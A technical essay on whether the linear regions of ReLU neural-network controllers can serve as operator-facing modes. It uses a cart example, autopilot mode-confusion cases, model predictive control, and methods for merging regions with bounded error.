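Many networks use tanh instead of ReLU. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and has no corners. Ten tanh neurons can produce almost the same commands as the cart controller:

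u = −0.1·[tanh(10(s + 0.9)) + tanh(10(s + 0.7)) + … + tanh(10(s − 0.9))].

The tanh controller's command never differs from the original by more than 0.025. If each controller drives a cart that starts at rest 10 units from the target, the two carts stay within 0.02 units of each other for the first seven steps. But the tanh controller has no linear regions, because its gain varies continuously with s and so no set of states with any area shares one affine law. An operator would still describe both carts as getting full command one way, full command the other way, and gentle correction in between.

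The three ReLU regions are also a good summary of the tanh controller. This makes the modes a property of the cart's behaviour, and regions one possible way to find them. Other ReLU networks could match the same behaviour just as closely with hundreds of regions.

Proofs of stability don't need matching regions either. Fabiani and Goulart (2021), in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, study when a ReLU network can replace a model predictive controller that stabilises a linear plant. They prove that the state still converges to the target if two quantities are small enough: the largest error in the command, and the rate at which that error can change with the state near the target. The network's regions may be completely different from the original controller's. The rate condition matters because the error in the gain can be larger than the error in the command.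 At the target, for example, the tanh controller's gain is 14% lower than the original's, although the cart still settles there.

### Modes that depend on past commands

Rosenkrans quotes a DC-9 captain's report from 2007. The airplane had levelled off at about 34,000 feet when the first officer cleaned the autopilot panel with a wet wipe and knocked the autopilot from altitude hold mode into climb mode. Neither pilot noticed the slow climb until an alert sounded at 34,250 feet.

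Just before and just after the wipe, the airplane had practically the same altitude and speed. Only the selected mode had changed. A network that computes its command from altitude and speed alone can't reproduce this, because the same inputs always lie in the same region and produce the same command. Many modes are of this kind. They store an earlier decision by the operator, or the fact that some event has already happened. (With a sampled controller, the law in force depends on the state at the last sample, but that memory lasts only one time step.)

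A designer can supply the missing memory by giving the network the selected mode as an extra input. The region then depends on both the operator's selection and the other inputs, and one selected mode may cover thousands of regions. A recurrent network, which passes some of its internal values to the next time step, can also respond to the past. Its regions divide the joint space of measurements and internal values, and an operator can't see the internal values.

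The lack of memory also has an advantage. On Asiana flight 214, what the autothrottle would do depended on how it had entered its current mode, and the pilots didn't know this rule. A network without memory can't have such a rule, so anyone who knows its present inputs can work out its command.

### Names and goals

A mode name such as "altitude hold" identifies a goal, but a linear region does not. A pattern such as 101001 records only which neurons are on, and its region is the set of states that produce that pattern. For instance, reversing the signs of the cart controller's output weights and bias leaves all three regions unchanged, but the controller then drives the cart away from the target.

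Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, adjust only the output layer of a trained ReLU controller, which leaves the regions unchanged because they depend only on the hidden layers. The adjustment makes the controller follow the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), the optimal law when no limit on states or commands matters, in the region containing the target. In a test with one layer of ten neurons, the original network did not bring the state exactly to the target, but the adjusted one did.

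To give a region a goal, an engineer has to combine its control law with the plant and work out where the machine is heading. Several proposals for new flight-deck displays also emphasise the machine's motion. According to Rosenkrans, Boeing's seven-mode design eliminates memorised rules for each mode and uses indications such as CLIMB and LEFT TURN. Walmsley replaced the A320's abbreviations with small pictures of the airplane's present and planned flight path. The first pilots to answer the survey preferred the pictures, but they judged still images without the workload of a real flight.

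Mumaw, a co-author of the Boeing report on missed mode changes, proposes adding a graphical display of what the autoflight system is doing and what it will do next. Mumaw writes that a handful of redesigns have reduced or removed confusion, but that the newest airliners have adopted few of the improvements, mainly because of training costs and the risk of certification delays. For a learned controller, the equivalent would be a display of the path the machine is about to follow, which simulation can compute without listing the regions.

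### Regions with a clear meaning

Some regions deserve a name, especially those where the command has reached its limit. When the cart receives full negative command, the gain is zero, so pushing the cart a little further from the target doesn't change the command. Operators have good reason to want to know about this saturation. Rosenkrans reports that US guidance recommends considering an audible alert when an autopilot nears the limits of its authority, or when it holds a sustained command to compensate for an unusual condition such as ice on one wing.

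An engineer can build these limits into the network itself, as with the clipping layer for the cart. Karg and Lucia do this for any trained ReLU controller by adding two layers. For each command, one added neuron is off at the upper limit and another is off at the lower limit. Unlike most neurons, these two have a plain meaning, so they could control indicator lights. Each of HalfCheetah's six motors can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which gives 3^6 = 729 combinations. Six indicators, one per motor, could show all of them.

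The region around the target can also deserve a name. In their test, Karg and Lucia used a mixed-integer program to prove that, from every state in a chosen starting set, the controller brings the plant into part of this region within six steps. In that part, they proved, the controller follows the LQR law and the plant converges without breaking any limit. "Settling" would be an accurate label for that part.

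In explicit model predictive control, every region has a meaning, at least for the designer. Each one corresponds to a set of active constraints, which are the limits that the optimal plan runs up against. The cart controller is in fact an example. Suppose that each time step costs the square of the position plus the square of the command. If the limits never mattered after the next command, all later steps together would cost

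2·(x1⁺)² + 2·x1⁺·x2⁺ + 1.5·(x2⁺)².

The best command u minimises this cost plus u². Substituting the plant's equations and setting the derivative to zero gives 4u + 2·x1 + 4·x2 = 0, so u = −(0.5·x1 + x2) = −s. If this value is not between −1 and 1, the best command is the nearer limit. The three regions are therefore the states where the best command is at the upper limit, between the limits, and at the lower limit.

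The meaning becomes harder to use when the controller plans two commands ahead. Each planned command can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, and all nine combinations occur. The controller applies only the first command, however, and its law takes only five different forms: u = 1, u = −1 and three laws for commands between the limits. One of these three applies when the cart is approaching the target fast from the positive side and the plan is to brake with full command at the next step:

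u = −(18·x1 + 46·x2 + 20)/41.

At position 4.5 and velocity −2.5, the local law gives 0.34, while the original controller gives 0.25. A designer can explain the difference as braking a little earlier because the next command will hit its limit, but an operator would hardly notice it. The local law is also a misleading guide to the goal. If it applied everywhere, the cart would settle at position −1.11, on the far side of the target, although the full controller still drives the cart toward the target.

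A set of active constraints contains the planned next command, which an operator would value even if the controller revises it one step later. A ReLU network trained to imitate the controller usually learns only the current command, so it omits the planned one.

The number of regions also grows quickly with the length of the plan. With limits on a single command and a plan of T steps, there can be up to 3^T sets of active constraints, or 6,561 for eight steps. Limits on the state add more. Fabiani and Goulart note that the resulting lookup tables can be too large for the controller's memory.

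A network that imitates the predictive controller need not have the same regions. *AReN* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2019) presents an algorithm that computes an upper limit on the number of affine pieces in the controller without solving for them, and then gives a ReLU architecture large enough to reproduce the controller exactly. But this guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Training may find other weights, and then the regions no longer correspond to sets of active constraints.

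Gain scheduling is a more familiar use of designed regions. An airplane's control surfaces become more effective as its speed rises, so an autopilot typically needs smaller gains at high speed. Engineers choose the speed range for each set of gains and can give a reason for each choice. But pilots don't treat these ranges as modes. An autopilot in altitude hold stays in altitude hold when its gains change, because its goal is the same. Gain scheduling is therefore a good precedent for using regions in engineering analysis, but not for showing them to an operator.

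A list of regions can also reveal a change of gain that matters a great deal. Consider again the altered cart controller, whose second neuron uses 0.6·x1 + x2 instead of s. Where both neurons are on, the original law was u = −1. The altered law is

u = 1 − (s + 1) + (0.6·x1 + x2 − 1) = 0.1·x1 − 1.

At position 10 and velocity 0, this command is zero, so a cart that starts at rest there never moves. Beyond position 10, the command is positive and pushes the cart away from the target. Test runs that start within a few units of the target might not reveal this, but an engineer who read the law for pattern 11 would see it immediately.

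### Degani and Heymann's test on the cart

The test runs a model of the machine alongside the simpler model in the user's head, and both respond to the events that the user can observe. The user's model passes if it always agrees with the machine on a list of the distinctions that matter for the task, includes every change that the machine makes and includes no change that the machine can't make.

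A program finds the smallest model that passes by merging internal states of the machine. It keeps two states separate if the task distinguishes them, or if the same event can lead from them to states that must be kept separate. Rosenkrans describes a partial formal analysis of a simplified guidance system for a regional jet, which found hidden modes, ignored inputs and surprising ways to enter and leave certain modes.

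Suppose the cart's operator only has to know which control law is in force, and a display shows after every sample whether s is below −1, between −1 and 1, or above 1. A model with three modes and all nine transitions is enough for this task. No smaller model would work, because merging any two modes would combine different laws.

For the padded controller, the machine's model has five modes, one for each full-dimensional region. The three middle strips have the same law, so they lead to the same next state from any given position and velocity. The test merges them and returns the original three modes. Displaying all five would still be correct, but not succinct.

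The result changes if the operator also has to predict the next mode. In all three states in this table, s = 1.5 and the controller outputs the full negative command.

| Position | Velocity | Next value of s | Next mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | proportional command |
| 10 | −3.5 | −1.5 | full positive command |
| −3 | 3 | 1.75 | full negative command |

An operator can't predict the next mode from the name of the current mode or a dial showing s, which is the third difficulty in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*. For the cart, a display that used only labels would need nine of them for the operator to predict one step ahead, because each mode would have to be split according to the mode that follows it. These nine sets depend on the plant as well as the controller, and some of their boundaries don't coincide with any neuron's boundary. It is simpler to show the operator the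 velocity as well as s.

In the altered controller, the same three labels do not even identify the current law, which is the easier task. With the cart at rest at position 10, the display would correctly show pattern 11. An operator who had learned to read this as "full negative command" would expect the cart to move towards the target, but it would stay at rest.

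## Can the regions be merged into a few meaningful ones?

Merging neighbouring regions that have exactly the same law reduces the padded cart controller from five regions to three. Hanin and Rolnick proved that nearly all the regions of a generic network have different slopes, so this would hardly reduce the number of regions in most trained controllers. To get a much shorter list, an engineer has to treat similar laws as identical, and the list then describes the controller only approximately. Researchers have grouped regions by their laws, their activation patterns and the action the network chooses. Others ignore the regions and fit a few new laws to the controller's commands.

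### Grouping regions with similar laws

Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, start with the regions that contain training data. Their program repeatedly merges the groups of regions with the most similar coefficients and offsets, considering only groups that are near each other, as judged by the average position of the data in each region. It then adds each group with fewer than about 30 data points to the nearest larger group and fits a new linear formula to the data in each remaining group.

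In one test, a network with ten hidden neurons predicted which home loans would default. The program merged the network's 62 regions into three. On new data, the merged model had an AUC of 0.839, slightly above the original network's 0.832. AUC measures how well a model separates two classes, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The three groups also made sense to a lender. In one of them, 90% of the borrowers defaulted, and the best predictor was whether a borrower was already behind on payments.

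A predictor can improve in this way because the program refits its formulas to what happened. A controller's formulas are meant to describe the network's commands, so any departure from those commands is an error, even if the different command would have been better.

Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020), in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, grouped laws whether or not their regions were neighbours. They used networks that recognise handwritten digits, and fewer than 1% of the images shared a region with another image. For each of a network's ten outputs, one per digit, they chose a set of typical laws, or "centres", so that every law was close to one of them. To classify a new image, they computed the network's law for it and replaced that law with the nearest centre.

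| Centres per output | One hidden layer | Inception | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.8% | 9.7% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 92.3% | 96.6% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 94.3% | 96.9% | 84.6% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 97.5% | 93.8% |
| Original network | 96.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

Inception and ResNet are deep image classifiers. Inception did no better than guessing with one centre per output, but was almost as accurate as the original network with ten. However, the original network still chooses the centres for each image, and that choice may carry much of the information about the digit. Sattelberg and colleagues present the method only as an analysis tool because they have no way to turn the centres into a simpler network.

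### Grouping similar activation patterns

*REALM* (Cheng, Na and Li, 2026) groups activation patterns instead of laws. It first trains a "student" network with one wide hidden layer to copy a deep network, because the student has far fewer regions. It then clusters the student's patterns into a chosen number of regimes, so that each regime is a union of the student's regions, and fits a linear formula to each regime. A separate linear model, called the explanatory gate, learns to predict the regime from the inputs, so that a person can see why an input belongs to its regime.

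When they predicted hourly bike rentals, the typical error was 142 bikes, compared with 203 for a single linear formula and 89 for the deep network. To test whether the choice of regime alone explained the accuracy, they replaced each formula with the regime's average. Performance fell on all six datasets, so the formulas matter too. In another test, they drew data from a surface with five flat pieces and set the number of regimes to five. The resulting boundaries matched the true ones more closely than those of two rival methods.

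Similar patterns often mean similar laws, since switching one neuron usually changes the law only slightly. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) clustered patterns in a language model and found groups with a single recognisable meaning, such as words for the patients in medical trials. They are unsure whether the benefits of describing networks this way outweigh the drawbacks.

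The cart controller is an exception. Its padded version has the patterns 100101 and 101001, which differ in two digits but have the same law. The patterns 101010 and 111010 differ in only one digit, but the law changes from −s to −1. A program that merged patterns with the fewest differing digits first would therefore join each full-command region to a proportional strip before it joined the strips to each other.

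Sudjianto, Sattelberg, Cheng, Black and their colleagues all worked with networks that make predictions. None of them tested these groupings on a controller.

### Fixing only some of the neurons

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) uses partial patterns, which fix some neurons as on or off and leave the rest free. In the padded cart controller, for example, the partial pattern `10****` covers all the states with the law u = −s, because only the first two neurons affect the command.

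Two programs search for partial patterns, which fix only some neurons as on or off, that guarantee a particular output, such as a certain choice of action. The first starts with the full pattern of a single input. It frees whole layers, beginning with the last, and then individual neurons, for as long as a verifier can still prove that the output stays the same. The inputs that match the resulting pattern form a convex polyhedron. The second program is faster. It records which neurons in one layer are on for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern for the verifier to check. These patterns tend to cover more inputs, but the inputs each one covers form a union of many polyhedra.

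Gopinath and colleagues tried both on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network has 300 hidden neurons and chooses among five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. One partial pattern in the fifth layer, for "clear of conflict", covered 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs. They proved a stricter version of it within five minutes. (For one of their safety proofs, they had to fix 48 of the layer's 50 neurons.)

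They also translated some patterns into plain ranges of distance, angle and speed. In one case, with the distance and both angles fixed, the advice was "clear of conflict" whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was correct and said they had not known it.

If a controller chooses from a fixed list of actions, its regions can be grouped by action without introducing any error in the command. The ACAS Xu network would have only five groups, which already have names. But the groups' boundaries may still be very complicated, and an operator can't tell from a name such as "strong left" how long the turn will last. Gopinath and colleagues analysed the network's response to individual inputs, not its behaviour over a whole flight.

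Partial patterns can outnumber full ones. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) converts a controller into a tree in which every node tests one neuron, and treats each branch as a smaller controller. A single layer of six neurons has 64 conceivable full patterns but 127 such branches, so an engineer still needs a way to choose among them.

### Replacing the controller with a few laws

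In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) divide the state space without using the network's regions. Their program places reference points in the state space and applies the linear law of the nearest point to each state. The states nearest to one point form a Voronoi cell.

The program begins with one cell and fits its law to the commands of a trained controller. It then retraces the controller's path. If the average command error within a cell becomes too large, it adds a new point, as long as the state is far enough from the existing point. Occasionally it merges neighbouring cells whose coefficients are all nearly equal. On MountainCar, where a car must gain momentum to climb out of a valley, the best replacement had 32 laws. Deproost and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times, and on average the replacements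 earned as much reward as the original controller.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) describes a later version that uses the critic, a second network trained alongside the controller to predict how much reward will follow from an action. The program adds points where the critic predicts the lowest reward for the current laws' actions. The table compares this version with one that chose its points at random, using averages over 20 runs.

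| Task | Original reward | Reward with critic | Laws with critic | Reward with random points | Laws with random points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal (navigation) | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

A few laws are enough for the two simple tasks. Landing the spacecraft takes about 56 laws, more than the 41 modes of an Airbus A320. The two-legged walker loses 28% of its reward even with 117 laws.

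One MountainCar run produced only three laws, and Deproost and colleagues could describe the car's behaviour in words. At the bottom of the valley, the middle law pushes the stationary car to the left. Higher up the left slope, another law pushes it to the right. When the car returns to the middle cell, the middle law now pushes it to the right because it is moving right. The last law then pushes it to the right with full force. A person could easily learn this sequence, but they would need to know the car's velocity to know which way the middle law is pushing it.

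An engineer can also limit the number of laws from the start. Wabartha and Pineau propose the HyperCombinator, a network architecture that lets the designer keep the number of linear laws small. They test it on control and navigation tasks and report a trade-off between interpretability and performance.

### How to keep a merged model sound

Most of these studies measure average accuracy or reward, but a proof about every state requires a limit on the largest error. Suppose an engineer replaces the laws of several regions with a single merged law. Within each region, the difference between the merged law and the original is an affine function of the state. If the region is bounded, the difference is largest at a corner, and linear programs can find its maximum size. Let ε be the largest difference over all these regions.

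Take a controller with a single input x. Its law is u = −x from 0 to 1 and u = −1.05x + 0.05 from 1 to 2. The merged law is

u = −1.025x + 0.0125.

| x | Original command | Merged command | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0125 | +0.0125 |
| 1 | −1 | −1.0125 | −0.0125 |
| 2 | −2.05 | −2.0375 | +0.0125 |

So ε = 0.0125, the smallest maximum error any straight line can have. A line with a smaller maximum error would have to be lower at both 0 and 2, so it would also be lower at 1, where the merged command is already too low.

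The original command always equals the merged command plus some error e between −0.0125 and 0.0125. The engineer doesn't need to know e at each state and can treat it as a disturbance, as Abate and colleagues do when they replace a machine's equations with a network. If the plant is x⁺ = x + 0.5u, the closed loop is

x⁺ = 0.4875x + 0.00625 + 0.5e.

The last term is at most 0.00625 in magnitude, so x⁺ lies between 0.4875x and 0.4875x + 0.0125. If the state starts between 0 and 2, the next state is between 0 and 0.9875, so the state never leaves the range from 0 to 2. Applying the upper bound repeatedly shows that the long-run value is at most 0.0125/0.5125, or about 0.024. These results hold for the original controller, although the proof uses only the merged law and ε.

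Leaving out e would give a wrong answer, because the state settles at about 0.012 under the merged law alone but at exactly 0 under the original controller. Even with e, the engineer can use the merged model to prove only that the state comes close to 0, not that it reaches 0. To complete the proof, the engineer can use the exact law near the target. After one step, the state is between 0 and 1, where the exact law u = −x halves it at every step.

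The disturbance is needed only if the network still controls the machine and the merged laws only describe the network. If the engineer installs the merged laws in the machine, as Deproost and colleagues do with their replacements, those laws are the controller and the engineer can analyse them directly. But the command may then jump where two laws meet, so under continuous feedback Le and Camlibel's theorem no longer rules out Zeno behaviour.

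### Fewer groups, smaller errors or simpler boundaries

In the example, the gains differ by 0.05 and each region has width 1. For any two neighbouring intervals of width w whose gains differ by Δ, the same calculation gives

ε = Δ·w/4.

The error depends on the size of the regions as well as the difference between their gains. If each interval were 100 units wide, the same two gains would give an error of 1.25.

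Comparing coefficients alone can therefore be misleading, and the result also depends on where the engineer puts zero on the scale. If y = x + 100, the same two laws become −y + 100 and −1.05y + 105.05. The commands haven't changed, but the offsets now differ by 5.05 instead of 0.05. A program that groups laws by coefficient distance might merge these two when they are written in x but not in y. Comparing the commands over the states in each region avoids this problem.

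The number of groups required for a given error rises quickly with the number of inputs, d. If the command bends evenly in every direction, halving the width of each group divides the error ε by four but multiplies the number of groups by 2^d. Real controllers' commands bend more in some places than in others, so a program can use fewer groups by making them larger where the command is nearly linear. For example, the Voronoi cells for LunarLander are small near the ground and near the height where the descent begins.

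The limit on ε determines which regions a program can merge. Suppose an engineer wants one law for the cart controller for all s between −2 and 2. The best choice is u = −(2/3)·s, whose largest error is 1/3, at s = −2, −1, 1 and 2. This error is a third of the largest command. Any limit below 1/3 would require at least two groups.

Simplifying the boundaries usually increases the error. If a group is an exact union of regions, its boundary can have thousands of faces. In the home-loan example, Sudjianto and colleagues reduced 62 formulas to three but kept the original network to look up which formula applies, so the boundaries were no simpler than before. A simpler boundary cuts across the regions and may put parts with different laws into the same group.

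Cheng and colleagues' linear gate predicted the regime with a rounded AUC of 1.000 for 30 regimes in a forest-type dataset, but only 0.74 for 150 regimes in a house-price dataset. Deproost and colleagues concede that their cell boundaries are hard to interpret because each depends on the positions of the neighbouring points. In their 2025 paper, they suggest dividing the state space along its axes in future, which would give rules such as "position above 3".

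Adding regimes doesn't always reduce the error. On the bike data, the error was lowest with ten regimes and rose with more. Cheng and colleagues attribute such effects to having less data per regime and to noise that pushes inputs across boundaries. Lack of data is less of a problem for a controller, because an engineer can compute the network's commands for as many inputs as needed. Sensor noise would still make a mode display flicker more often as the number of boundaries grows.

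### Why a small command error can change the outcome

Near the boundary between two regions of attraction, or basins, even a tiny change in the command can decide where the machine ends up.

The altered cart controller has such a boundary. Under its law for pattern 11, u = 0.1·x1 − 1, a cart at rest just short of position 10 returns to the target, and one just beyond it runs off. Suppose that merging adds 0.01, only 1% of the cart controller's original maximum, to the command throughout this region. The balance point then moves to 9.9. For a cart at rest at 9.95, the command changes from −0.005 to +0.005, so the cart never returns to the target, where it would have settled under the original law.

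Treating the error as a disturbance avoids a false answer here. With ε = 0.01, the balance point could be anywhere from 9.9 to 10.1, so we can't tell from the merged model what happens to a cart that starts at rest in this range. A simulation of the merged law without the disturbance would give a single outcome, which could be wrong. The taxiing aircraft of Vincent and Schwager also has two stable equilibria, so a merged version of its laws would also need to treat the error as a disturbance.

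Deproost and colleagues had this kind of problem in their 2025 experiments. In SimpleGoal, the controller has to reach a corner of a square without falling into a pit in the middle, which carries a penalty of 10. One replacement with 13 laws had a command map much like the original controller's, but it failed to avoid the pit from several important states. Across 85 replacements, each tested from 1,000 starting points, the average reward was 12.7, compared with 16.6 for the original. About 11,000 of the runs had unusually low rewards, averaging −8.

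The critic in the 2026 version is meant to direct new laws to where errors greatly reduce the reward. But the program ranks states by predicted reward, so a state can rank as poor simply because it is far from the goal. Ranking them by how much predicted reward the replacement loses compared with the original would be better, although the critic is a trained network and can be wrong near a basin boundary.

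### Do the merged groups work as modes?

Modes should stay the same when engineers retrain a controller, or operators will have to learn them again. Neither Voronoi study tested this. Each made many replacements for a single trained controller per task, and even for the same controller, the list of laws depended on the settings. When Deproost and colleagues reduced the minimum distance between points from 0.6 to 0.3 in SimpleGoal, the number of laws rose from three to nine. For MountainCar, one of their methods produced 32 laws and the other about six. These numbers depend on how closely the engineer wants to approximate the controller, so they don't show that it has a natural number of modes.

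The evidence from prediction tasks is mixed. Sudjianto and colleagues repeated their procedure 100 times on each of four datasets. The number of groups averaged 4.0 (standard deviation 1.3) for house prices and 9.4 (standard deviation 3.0) for an artificial problem with two circles. They don't report whether the groups covered the same inputs each time. REALM's accuracy varied little over five runs on most datasets, but different regimes can give the same accuracy.

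Sattelberg and colleagues compared the laws of differently built networks by fitting a linear map that converts one network's laws into approximations of another's. Laws converted from ResNet to Inception classified 98.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for Inception's own laws. Laws converted from Inception to the network with one hidden layer did less well, classifying 88.7% correctly, compared with 96.0% for that network's own laws. They caution that some similarity is expected because all the networks learned the same task. The result suggests that networks share behaviour, but it doesn't show that an operator could keep the same list of modes after changing networks.

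A mode should also help a person predict what the machine will do. The loan groups matched what lenders already believed, ACAS Xu experts confirmed some of the rules, and the three MountainCar laws are easy to follow. But in each case, someone who already understood the problem judged a finished explanation, without having to use it while the machine was running.

None of these studies tested merged regions with operators. An experiment could show some people the merged modes and others the machine's planned path, and ask both groups to predict what the machine will do in the next few seconds. It should include states near basin boundaries and a retrained controller, because the merged modes are most likely to mislead people in those cases.
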